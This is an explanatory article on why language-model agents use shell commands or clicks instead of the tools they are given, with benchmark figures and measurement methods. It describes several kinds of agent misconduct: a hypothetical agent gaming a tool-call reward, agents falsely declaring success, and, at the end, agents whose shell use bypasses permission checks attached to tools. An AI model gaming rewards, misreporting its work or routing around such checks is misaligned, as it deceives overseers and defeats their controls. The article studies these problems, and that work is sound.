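# Tool avoidance in language-model agents: why an agent uses raw commands instead of the tools it was given, and what reduces it

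## What does it mean for an agent to avoid a tool?

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching files, running programs or clicking on a screen. It works step by step until it finishes the task or hits a limit. Developers usually give an agent a few purpose-built tools, such as one that edits files. Many also give it a general command line, which can do nearly everything those tools do. Tool avoidance is when an agent has a suitable tool but does the same work another way, usually with raw shell commands.

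"Tool avoidance" is not a standard term. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "adoption gap" for the difference between the tools an agent could use and those it does use. The agents in that study could click through a desktop instead. Work on reinforcement learning uses "tool-use collapse" when tool use falls towards zero during training. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep the bounds of their task, has no set term and describes agents "defaulting to risky general-purpose alternatives". These expressions are not quite synonyms, since an adoption gap is measured at one moment while a collapse happens over time. What the agent does instead of using the tools also differs from study to study.

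### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does the rest. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes the user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or replies. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop as the core logic that connects the user, the model and the tools.

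In each turn, the harness sends the model the task, the list of available tools and the history so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the history and starts the next turn. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness of this kind for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* so that they could vary its parts one at a time. When a call fails, their harness returns the error message to the model as an ordinary result instead of ending the run. It allows at most 300 steps per task.

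A trace is the full record of a run. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) represents it as the task prompt followed by alternating actions and observations. The model rereads the accumulated history at every step, so a route with more steps usually costs more to run.

### Provided tools, the shell and a running example

A provided tool is a named function with a fixed set of arguments. The edit tool in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' harness takes a file path, the old text, the new text and an option to replace every occurrence, and it can only replace text. A shell tool takes a command as a string, which can run any program or script that the machine will run.

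Coding agents commonly have both a shell and dedicated tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) lists the default tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as Read, Grep, Glob, Edit, Write and Bash, alongside built-in subagents; Codex has similar file tools, a shell and a structured patching tool. *SWE-Edit* (2026) starts from a simpler Anthropic reference design with one shell tool and one file editor. Evaluators also provide both types of tool. *Standard Tools*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, includes a sample task that gives the model a bash session and a text editor.

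Take, then, a coding agent with four provided tools (search, view, edit and run-tests) plus bash. The first three have direct shell equivalents, which Xu and colleagues tabulate for their own, very similar tools: `grep` or `find` for searching, `head` or `sed -n` for viewing, `sed -i` or a `perl` one-liner for replacing text. A user reports that requests to a web service time out too early. The agent finds the line `TIMEOUT = 30` in `settings.py` and needs to make it 60. It could call the edit tool with the path, the old text and the new text. Instead it calls bash with this command:

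`sed -i 's/TIMEOUT = 30/TIMEOUT = 60/' settings.py`

The file changes and the tests pass.

The two routes can still give different results. Suppose the file also contains the line `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 300`. The old text now occurs twice, since it is also part of the longer line. An edit tool built like Fan, Zhang and colleagues' would reject the call as ambiguous and require more surrounding text. The `sed` command changes both lines, which also sets the upload timeout to 600, and prints nothing. Their edit tool also checks that the agent has read the file before editing and runs a quick syntax check on Python files afterwards, while an edit through bash skips both checks.

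### What counts as avoidance

An agent avoids a tool when three things hold together:

1. A provided tool could have done the work.
2. The harness had shown that tool to the model, with its arguments and description, when the model chose.
3. The agent did the same work by another route.

Each condition excludes cases that look like avoidance in a trace. The read tool in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' harness returns an error for files above a size limit, with a suggestion to use `head` or `sed` through bash instead. An agent that follows this suggestion is not avoiding a tool, because no suitable one is available. Xu and colleagues noticed that their agents went back to bash late in a run, probably to execute tests. This was not avoidance either, because their set-up had no test tool. The running example does have a test tool, so calling `pytest` through bash would count as avoidance there.

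It is easy to overlook whether the model saw the tool, because a harness with many tools often shows only some of them. Fan, Li and colleagues had 120 desktop tools, but a retrieval step showed the model only the 18 best matches. The model could not choose any of the others at that step.

The last condition is that the agent did the work. Some runs end with the agent declaring success on a task it has not completed. Fan, Li and colleagues count these false successes separately (33.0% of tasks for the weaker of their two models). They are right to do so, because an agent that gives up early has not used another method to get the result.

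Here, "avoid" describes a pattern in the trace and doesn't imply a motive or a fault. If `settings.py` had contained only one timeout line, the `sed` command would have been a good edit, but it would still count as avoidance.

### Four things that are not avoidance

Sometimes an agent does not need a provided tool, or has none that applies. Fan, Li and colleagues classify 79 of their 309 desktop tasks, such as solving a CAPTCHA, as solvable only by looking at the screen. Low tool use on those tasks is not evidence of the agent's habits.

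An agent may also invent a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses "tool hallucination" to mean either making up a tool or using one that is irrelevant to the request. A model with no tools might, for instance, fabricate a function that returns the current time, along with its output. Fan, Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they removed the provided tools and left only bash. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of their smallest model's runs ended after it called tools that the harness no longer offered. This is close to the reverse of avoidance, because the model kept calling named tools when only the shell was available.

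Malformed calls, in which the agent picks the right tool but gets the call wrong, are harder to separate from avoidance. Suppose the timeout agent first calls the edit tool but writes `TIMEOUT=30` without the spaces. The exact match fails, and the agent turns to `sed`. The edit call is malformed, while the `sed` command meets all three conditions for avoidance. But the command has a visible reason, the failed edit, which a tally that excludes failed calls would hide. Malformed calls also happen with raw commands. Xu and colleagues found that the model Qwen3Coder-30B made about one syntax error per run when it had only bash, and almost none once it also had search, view, edit and create tools.

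Agents can also call tools too often. Yin and colleagues tested this by giving a model a request and a tool that could not serve it, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should respond that it lacks the necessary tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, instead used the irrelevant tool or made up a suitable one in 54.7% of cases, and reinforcement learning on tool tasks raised that rate. The same agent can overuse some tools and avoid others, so a remedy that only increases the number of calls may reduce avoidance but worsen overuse.

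### Three routes around a tool

The agent in the running example edits files with shell commands instead of the edit tool. In other studies, agents click on a screen or reason without any tool. Results from one setting apply only partly to another, because these alternatives differ in what they can do and the resources they use.

A shell can do everything that ordinary file tools do. Xu and colleagues relied on this to design tools that added no capability beyond bash, so that agents were choosing only between interfaces. An agent can also combine several operations in one shell command, so bypassing the tools can save steps.

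On a desktop, only some applications have provided tools, and these tools return text, although the agent may need to see what happened on screen. Clicking works across applications, but each screenshot in Fan, Li and colleagues' system uses roughly 2,000 tokens (the units of text or image that a model processes), and screen coordinates become outdated when a window changes. An agent that ignores a suitable desktop tool is therefore more likely to be working inefficiently than an agent that prefers `sed`.

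A model can multiply two numbers by unaided reasoning instead of calling a calculator, but it cannot edit `settings.py` that way, because reasoning alone changes nothing outside the model. The closest equivalent in the running example would be an agent that reads the code, concludes that the tests would pass and never runs them. The trace would show no raw command, and the conclusion would go unchecked. Fan, Zhang and colleagues guard against this by instructing the model to claim a test passed only if it ran the test.

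Measured rates of tool avoidance are the findings least likely to carry over between these settings. For example, the rate at which agents avoid screen clicks is not an estimate of how often coding agents bypass their edit tool. Explanations may apply across settings better, particularly those about training, because in all three a reward based only on the final result does not depend on how the agent reached it. These explanations still need to be tested separately in each setting.

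### Two ways to count it

The adoption rate is the share of tasks on which the agent calls a provided tool at least once. It depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Suppose the timeout agent is given ten tasks, two of which only require installing software, which none of its four tools can do. The other eight are tool-reachable, meaning that at least one provided tool could do part of the work. If the agent calls a provided tool on six of those eight, its adoption rate is 60% of all tasks and 75% of the tool-reachable ones. Counting only tool-reachable tasks raises the rate for the better of Fan, Li and colleagues' two models from 17.8% to 23.9%.

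A single call is enough to mark a task as adopted, however, so the measure misses most of what happens inside a run. The substitution rate looks there. It is the share of operations that a provided tool could have done but the agent did by raw command. Here is an invented count for one of the agent's longer runs:

| Operation | Total | By provided tool | By bash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 5 | 2 | 3 |
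| View | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Edit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Run tests | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The substitution rate is 60% overall (12 out of 20) and 100% for edits. The task still counts as fully adopted because the agent called provided tools. Neither column includes commands with no provided equivalent, such as `git status`.

Tool avoidance has to be measured in operations rather than calls, because one bash command can search a file, change it and run the tests. When Xu and colleagues split the commands of bash-only agents into their underlying operations, they found an average of 1.15 per step for Qwen3Coder-30B and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 1.5 operations per command, the twelve bash operations in the table would take eight calls. Since there are also eight calls to provided tools, counting calls would give a substitution rate of 50% instead of the true 60%.

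Published figures often give the share of calls that went through bash, which can overstate avoidance. Fan, Zhang and colleagues report that Mistral-Medium-3.5 sent 71.9% of its actions through bash on Terminal-Bench and 40.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Those shares include builds and test runs for which their harness had no other tool, so they don't show how often the model avoided a tool it had.

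### How training enters

An agent's tool habits come largely from how developers trained the model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good behaviour, which may be whole traces from people or a stronger model, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce the same text. A model fine-tuned on traces full of `sed` commands will therefore tend to use `sed`.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times without an example to copy. A program scores these attempts, called rollouts, and training makes the choices in higher-scoring rollouts more likely and those in lower-scoring ones less likely. For instance, Fan, Li and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per task and scored each one relative to the others.

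The score is called the reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right, though developers can also reward intermediate steps. In the running example, the tests pass whether the agent used the edit tool or `sed`, so the outcome reward is the same for both and doesn't train a model that already tends to use `sed` to use the edit tool instead.

A developer might therefore add a small reward for every call to the edit tool. This could lead to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. For example, the agent could use the edit tool to add a blank line to `settings.py` and then delete it, and change the timeout with `sed` as before. It would earn the extra reward twice and have a perfect adoption rate for that task.

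## How often do agents leave provided tools unused?

How often agents leave tools unused varies widely by model. On desktop tasks where a tool would help, some models call one in more than four-fifths of their successful runs, and others almost never do. Most of the measured rates come from desktop agents, which can click on the screen instead of calling a tool. Far more records of everyday use exist for coding agents, which usually have a shell, but those records are harder to interpret because they rarely show which tools the agent had.

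### The 36.3% figure

Fan, Li and colleagues start from a report that even strong models call tools on only 36.3% of tasks. The figure comes from the benchmark introduced in *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark adds 158 tools to desktop tasks in programs such as LibreOffice and VS Code. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. At every step, the agent can either call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. Human reviewers judged that a tool would make 250 of the 361 tasks substantially more efficient.

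Jia and colleagues tested six models and one multi-agent system. With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest "Tool Invocation Rate" (36.3%) and Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest (10.9%).

This rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved while also making the right choice about tools, which means calling at least one where a tool would help and none where it would not. Despite its name, it does not measure how often the agent called a tool. An agent that called a tool on all of 100 suitable tasks but solved only 40 would score 40%. The rate therefore cannot exceed the agent's accuracy, which was 43.3% for Claude. About a third of Claude's 36.3% comes from tasks it solved while rightly using no tool.

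In the more detailed results, however, Claude solved 42.4% of the 250 tasks where a tool would help, and it called a tool in about 83% of those successes (35.3% of the 250 tasks). How often it called a tool in failed runs is unknown, so its adoption rate on these tasks could be anywhere from 35.3%, if it never did, to 92.9%, if it always did.

### Newer desktop models

*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) applied the same measure to newer models, using the 333 tasks that an agent can complete. The table gives results for the 238 tasks where a tool would help. The last two columns are calculated from the others, as for Claude 4 Sonnet above.

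| Model | Tasks solved | Solved with a tool call | Share of successes with a tool call | Possible adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 42.0% | 84% | 42–92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 37.4% | 84% | 37–93% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.1% | 28.2% | 76% | 28–91% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 37.8% | 13.0% | 34% | 13–75% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.6% | 0.8% | 2% | 1–59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 27.7% | 0.0% | 0% | 0–72% |

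Qwen3.5-397B solved almost as many of these tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly ever used a tool. Its overall Tool Invocation Rate was still 11.7%, nearly all of it from the other 95 tasks, where not using a tool was the right choice. A model that never uses its tools can therefore get a respectable score on this measure. Model size doesn't explain the difference in tool use either, since GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model specialised in desktop work, called a tool in 85% of its successes on the tasks where one would help.

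Heavy tool use also doesn't mean that the tools are helping. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 61.9% of the tasks when it could only click, and 48.4% when it also had tools. But the evidence conflicts. Jia and colleagues found that tools raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 40.1% to 43.3%, while Hu and colleagues found that they lowered it from 47.7% to 43.5%. The two studies disagree mostly about the model's accuracy when it can only click.

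### One model with and without reasoning

Fan, Li and colleagues counted tool calls in every run, including failed ones, so their figures are true adoption rates. They compared two versions of a small model: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before acting, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which does not. Both attempted 309 of the OSWorld-MCP tasks five times each, with the same harness, prompt template and tools.

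The reasoning version is the one whose adoption rate was 23.9% of tool-reachable tasks (55 of 230). The non-reasoning version called a tool on 32 tasks, or 13.9% of the reachable ones. Having tools raised the reasoning version's score by 4.0 points compared with clicking alone, from 30.5% to 34.5%, but lowered the other's by 5.9 points, from 25.4% to 19.5%. Both changes were more than twice their standard error. Results for some of the applications show how uneven this was:

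| Application | Reasoning: tasks with a tool call | Reasoning: change in score | Non-reasoning: tasks with a tool call | Non-reasoning: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 21% | +0.4 | 0% | −9.8 |
| Word processor | 52% | −6.1 | 22% | −15.1 |
| Slides | 40% | −1.7 | 40% | −3.2 |
| VS Code | 14% | +11.5 | 19% | −11.4 |
| VLC media player | 0% | +15.3 | 0% | −10.6 |
| GIMP image editor (no tools) | 0% | +6.9 | 0% | −23.1 |

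Avoidance was clearest in VLC, where neither version called any of the 12 tools, although the tools could have helped on 16 of the 17 tasks. The reasoning version still solved 40% of the VLC tasks by clicking.

The reasoning version's largest gain in the table was also in VLC, where it used no tools, so tool use cannot explain that gain. The non-reasoning version lost most in GIMP, which had no tools available. Fan, Li and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and random variation. They leave these applications out when counting where tools helped, but the overall figures include them. Across all 309 tasks, the 4.0-point gain amounts to about 12.4 extra tasks solved. VLC accounts for 2.6 of these, or roughly a fifth of the net gain.

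The reasoning version used tools heavily in the word processor, where it succeeded on 42% of the tasks on which it called a tool and 82% of those on which it didn't. Fan, Li and colleagues suggest this was because it used tools on harder tasks and got the tools' arguments wrong. Making more calls might not have helped, and when they later rewarded the model for tool calls, its accuracy on new tasks did not improve.

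The non-reasoning version ignored the spreadsheet tools, made up tool names and falsely declared success about 1.5 times as often as the reasoning version. Fan, Li and colleagues call this "association and not mechanism", because the two versions differ in more than whether they write out their reasoning. Any of those other differences could have changed how they handle tools. Switching reasoning on and off within a single model would be a better test of whether reasoning itself improves tool use.

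The harness may matter too. When Hu and colleagues tested the same non-reasoning version, adding tools lowered its score by only 0.8 points. In their set-up, the model almost never called a tool in a successful run, so the tools had little opportunity to help or harm it.

### Code-search tools left unused for grep

Coding agents often navigate a codebase with `grep`, which returns lines that contain a given text. It does not directly show how parts of a program depend on each other. Researchers have built tools that do, but agents have been slow to adopt them.

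Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, gave an agent an optional tool that showed which functions call which. In a pilot on 20 SWE-bench tasks, the agent mostly used plain `grep` instead, though they don't report a rate. This may not have been a bad choice. In a separate comparison, an agent that relied on `grep` located all the relevant functions on 83.2% of tasks, compared with 59.5% for an agent built around a graph of the code.

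In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026), Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 never called a newly provided tool in 51 of 88 runs (58%), even though the prompt told it to call the tool before making any edits. The tool takes a file and lists the files connected to it. The agent also had its usual search and read tools, so the alternatives to the new tool were mostly other provided tools, not only a shell.

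The rate varied sharply with the kind of task:

- The agent called the tool in 6 of 27 runs where a keyword search could find all the files it needed.
- It called the tool in none of 30 runs where the files were connected through chains of imports, which is what the tool was built to trace.
- It called the tool in all 31 runs where the necessary files had no wording in common with the task.

Paipuru suggests that the model uses the tool only when a task seems difficult. That could be right, but he reports getting the 31-out-of-31 result after improving the prompt, so the prompt may explain some or all of the difference.

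The missed calls probably did hurt the agent's performance. On the import-chain tasks, the agent opened only 76.4% of the files it needed, so the tool could have helped considerably. On the tasks with hidden connections, it opened 99.4%, compared with 76.2% for an agent without the tool. These figures don't show whether the edits were correct. The study also has a single author and uses one codebase of about 3,500 lines, which is small enough for an agent to explore without much help.

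### What coding agents call in everyday use

The largest record of everyday use comes from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. The September 2026 release contains 1,996,558 tool calls, which include:

| Kind of call | Share of all calls |
|---|---|
| Shell: general commands, including `sed` | 15.7% |
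| Shell: file commands such as `cat`, `ls` and `find` | 12.3% |
| Shell: `git` and GitHub commands | 10.5% |
| Shell: builds and scripts | 5.9% |
| Shell: network commands | 1.6% |
| Read tools | 14.7% |
| Edit tools | 14.0% |
| Text search, by tool or by shell | 7.7% |
| Write tools | 2.3% |
| MCP tools that users installed | 1.4% |

The five shell rows add up to about 46% of all calls. This is not a rate of tool avoidance, because it includes `git`, build and network commands, which alone make up 18% of all calls.

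Even file commands such as `cat` are ambiguous, because the sessions come from eight main agents with different tools. Tools can also differ between one company's products. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes a code-review agent that had its own tool for listing directories, while the company's command-line agent had `grep`, `glob` and `view` for exploring code. An `ls` command would duplicate a dedicated tool only in the code-review agent.

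SWE-chat's categories also don't cleanly separate provided tools from raw commands. The `sed -i` command from the running example would count as a general shell command, like `sleep` and `docker`, rather than a file command. The text-search row combines the provided Grep tool with `grep` run in the shell, so it cannot show which one the agents preferred.

The 1.4% of calls that went to user-installed MCP tools is compatible with both heavy use and almost complete avoidance, because Baumann and colleagues don't give the number of sessions that had such tools installed. If every session had them, they would account for 1.4% of the calls in those sessions. If only one session in twenty did, and those sessions were of typical length, the share would be 28%.

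The sample is also limited, since around 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code and about 16% from the codebase of the company that makes the logging software. Sessions whose output the user abandoned may be missing altogether.

An agent that lacks tools can easily appear to be avoiding them. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) studied traces from five bug-fixing agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. Most of the agents relied on simple bash scripts, but many had no debugger or program-analysis tools to use instead. The developers of some agents had also set the sequence of steps in advance, which left the model little choice.

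### Comparing the rates

How often an agent uses its tools depends on the harness as well as the model. The OSWorld-MCP harness normally shows the model only the tools for the application in use. When Jia and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, the share of its successes that involved a tool fell from 82% to 69% on tasks where a tool would help. Differences between models in the same harness are therefore more informative than differences between studies, particularly when they are as large as the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B.

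The unit of counting matters on the desktop too, because one tool call can replace several clicks. Fan, Li and colleagues' reasoning model used a provided tool in only 2.8% of its steps, but that figure can't be compared directly with 23.9% of reachable tasks. In an example from Jia and colleagues, installing a VS Code extension takes one tool call or at least four steps on the screen. An agent that installed one extension each way would do half the work with tools, but tool calls would make up at most a fifth of its steps.

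None of these studies reports a substitution rate, such as how often a coding agent with an edit tool changes files with `sed` instead. SWE-chat could supply an estimate because most of its sessions come from Claude Code, whose default tools are known, and its logs contain the shell commands. Someone could split those commands into separate operations, as Xu and colleagues did for their own agents, and calculate the rate.

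## Is the shell sometimes the better choice?

The shell is often the better choice for strong models. In three studies from 2026, most of the stronger models did about as well with a shell alone as with a shell plus provided tools, usually at lower cost. The weakest models did better with the tools. But these studies mainly scored the finished work, which an agent can complete through the shell while skipping a review or permission check that the developer attached to a tool.

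### Office work with and without a shell

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on workplace tasks. Each model attempted the same tasks through five interfaces:

- provided tools, with no shell
- provided tools plus bash
- bash alone
- bash plus a folder where the agent could save its own scripts and reuse them on later tasks
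- programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program whose only permitted actions are calls to the provided tools

The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with a chat service, a file store, a code host, a project tracker and 17 simulated coworkers. Mak and colleagues used 174 of its tasks and scored them by the checkpoints the agent reached. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. A language model graded the agent's work on these against a list of criteria.

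The table shows the average score, with the average number of tokens per task in brackets.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 44.9% (945k) | 45.3% (465k) | 41.1% (397k) | 39.8% (328k) |
| Bash and tools | 67.2% (569k) | 66.3% (508k) | 47.2% (396k) | 45.5% (257k) |
| Bash only | 69.4% (264k) | 67.1% (377k) | 48.5% (215k) | 44.6% (176k) |
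| Bash and saved scripts | 67.1% (249k) | 66.4% (436k) | 46.9% (237k) | 45.9% (228k) |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (406k) | 45.1% (242k) | 40.1% (337k) | 37.8% (256k) |

Agents with only bash scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher than agents with only tools on TheAgentCompany and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents, and they used 19% to 72% fewer tokens.

The larger gap may partly reflect the choice of tools. TheAgentCompany has no ready-made tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote a catalogue of 60, none of which runs a program. An agent with only that catalogue can write code but has no direct way to execute it, so it differs from an agent with a shell in capability as well as interface. The gap was widest in software engineering, where being unable to run code would matter most, and the agents without a shell failed mainly by leaving work incomplete or hitting access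 and environment errors.

On APEX-Agents, the researchers kept the benchmark's own 20 tools. These tools don't run programs either, but the tasks depend more on professional judgement, which a shell doesn't supply. Under all five interfaces, the agents failed mostly by omitting requirements, misapplying rules and giving wrong figures.

### Does adding tools to the shell help?

An agent that avoids its tools also has a shell, so the more relevant comparison is bash alone against bash with tools. Averaged over the two models, adding the tools changed the score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +1.9) and by −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +1.9). A gain of more than about two points is therefore unlikely on either benchmark. Adding the tools also raised token use by 35% to 116%.

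The agents still used the tools a lot. Mak and colleagues report these median numbers of calls per task:

| Benchmark | All calls, with bash and tools | Shell calls, with bash and tools | Shell calls, with bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 13.5 | 6 (both models) | 11 (Opus 4.8), 14 (GPT-5.5) |
| APEX-Agents | 11.5 | 3 (both models) | 8 (Opus 4.8), 7 (GPT-5.5) |

The agents appear to have made over half of their calls to the provided tools on TheAgentCompany and about three-quarters on APEX-Agents. This is a rough estimate, because it comes from subtracting one median from another and the shell figures leave out tasks on which the agent never used the shell. When the agents had tools, they made roughly half as many shell calls, but their scores did not detectably improve. So these two models did not avoid their tools entirely, and they might have cost less to run if they had.

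These figures don't give a substitution rate. When the agents also had tools, a typical shell call on TheAgentCompany contained three commands, and Mak and colleagues don't separate those a tool could have replaced from those it couldn't.

Agents also build tools when they have none. Of the 15 saved scripts they used most on TheAgentCompany, ten did work that the missing catalogue covered, such as handling files in the file store or sending chat messages. The scripts made individual shell calls shorter but didn't detectably improve scores either.

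### Six interfaces with similar capabilities

Xu and colleagues, whose added tools do nothing that bash can't, took 65 real software issues and had three models attempt each one ten times through each of six interfaces, which makes 11,700 runs. Use of the added tools varied a great deal:

| Interface | Difference from bash alone | How much the agents used it |
|---|---|---|
| Bash only | None | Not applicable |
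| Simple tools | Adds tools to search, view, replace text and create files | Heavily, throughout the run |
| Plain-language search | Adds a helper model that turns a request into shell searches | Much less, mostly near the start |
| Hypothesis tracker | Adds a place to record a theory about the bug | Fewer than five calls in most runs |
| Scratchpad | Adds a place for free-form notes | Fewer than ten calls in most runs of the two stronger models |
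| Python only | Replaces bash with Python code | Heavily, as it was the only tool |

Each model's success rate was similar across all six interfaces, so bypassing the simple tools would not have cost these agents much on average.

The usage figures also show that a rarely called tool is not necessarily a bad one. The scratchpad was close to useless, because the models mostly filled it with reasoning they would have written anyway. But the search helper affected what the agents read. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened 64.3% of the relevant files, compared with 57.8% using bash alone, although more of the files it opened were irrelevant.

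### Simple tools make weak models more consistent

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. Xu and colleagues measured this with pass^k, which estimates the chance that *k* attempts at a task would all succeed. For a task with *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded, it is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure. The researchers then average it over tasks.

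Suppose an agent solves the timeout task in eight of ten attempts. Its pass^1 is its success rate, 0.8. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of those groups contain only successes, so pass^5 is 0.22. Its pass^9 is zero, because any nine of the ten attempts include at least one failure.

Consistency can improve while average success stays the same. An agent that solves each of two tasks half the time averages 50%, with a pass^9 of about zero. An agent that always solves one task and never solves the other also averages 50%, but its pass^9 is 0.5. A user would probably prefer the second agent, since it's clear which task to give it.

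The simple tools were the only addition that improved consistency for all three models:

| Model | pass^9, bash only | pass^9, with simple tools | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | −32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | +20% |

Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, gained most. Its pass^9 rose more than fourfold, but from a very low base. With 65 tasks, the increase is equivalent to the model reliably solving about five more tasks. When Xu and colleagues ran 30 attempts per task instead of ten, the score still rose, from 0.027 to 0.087. On three other sets of coding tasks, the tools raised this model's pass^5 by between 8.0 and 15.6 percentage points. Kimi K2.5 gained between 0 and 4.4 points on the same sets.

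This is probably because the tools prevented small mistakes. With bash alone, Qwen3Coder-30B made 3.11 errors per run in its commands and edits, while each of the stronger models made fewer than 0.6. The simple tools cut Qwen's program-breaking edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run. Its calls aimed at the wrong file or directory rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools report mistakes that can go unreported in the shell. Xu and colleagues didn't directly test whether fewer errors caused the better consistency.

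For the stronger models, the tools made results slightly more consistent but used a fifth more input tokens, partly because these models had been combining several operations in each shell command. Whether the gain justifies the extra tokens depends on how much an occasional failure matters. A developer who reruns failed tasks automatically might reasonably prefer bash, while one who can't easily detect failures might prefer the tools.

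### Model strength and type of task

The harness study by Fan, Zhang and colleagues points the same way. They compared bash alone with bash plus provided tools on three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and on Mistral-Medium-3.5. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified, with tools | SWE-Bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, with tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
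|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron model did much better with tools, but the largest did better with bash alone, which also cut its cost per task by 53% on SWE-Bench Verified and 30% on Terminal-Bench.

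A strong model can still do better with tools than with bash alone. With tools, Mistral-Medium-3.5 had the highest SWE-Bench score of the four models, but it scored 23 points lower without them. Almost a third of its bash-only runs on that benchmark ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with tools. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks centre on the command line, it did better with bash alone. The right interface therefore depends on the task, the model's training and its general ability.

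Some of these differences may be noise. Fan, Zhang and colleagues ran each task once per setting, and Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the largest Nemotron's gain there comes from five tasks. The smallest Nemotron's loss was the only statistically significant difference on that benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, the differences were significant for every model except the 120B one.

The bash-only setting changed the instructions as well as the list of tools, and it lacked the edit tool's automatic checks. Some of the tools' benefit could come from those checks.

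Removing an agent's tools is also a harsher test than letting it choose. Many of the smallest Nemotron's failures came from calling tools that no longer existed, which would not happen to an agent that had an edit tool and chose `sed`. Mistral-Medium-3.5 got its best SWE-Bench results by using bash alongside its tools. The bash-only scores measure how well a model performs when it has to do everything in the shell, so they don't measure how much performance it loses by choosing the shell for one edit.

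### An answer without the work

Shell access can also lead an agent to stop too early. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a personal computer by clicking and typing on its screen, some of which also have bash. It found that agents with a shell and no guidance tended to work out an answer in the shell and stop, without carrying out the requested steps in the applications.

Adding bash lowered the score of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, by 13.2 points, even though the bash tool's description included an instruction to use it only for reading and processing data. In this study, the alternative to bash was the screen, not a set of provided tools, but the same problem could arise with tools whenever the user wants an action and not just an answer. For example, an agent might find a customer's address in a database but not update the delivery.

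### When avoidance does harm although the task succeeds

Developers often attach safeguards to particular tools. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, for example, tells users to refer to tools by name in permission rules. This works well as long as the agent uses the tools that the rules cover.

According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through Bash and the programs that Bash starts. Different controls govern the two paths, and a control on one "does not automatically cover the other".

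The developer Markus Eisele describes a harmless example in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026). He wanted an agent to change some Java code and leave the configuration alone, so he wrote a check to run before the agent's file-writing tool. The agent made the edits he had asked for, but with a different tool, so the check never ran. He noticed only when he looked at the tool calls. This was not tool avoidance in the sense used here, because the agent used another tool it was given. But a shell command can bypass a check in the same way, and Eisele notes that his improved check, which covers four editing tools, still doesn't cover the shell.

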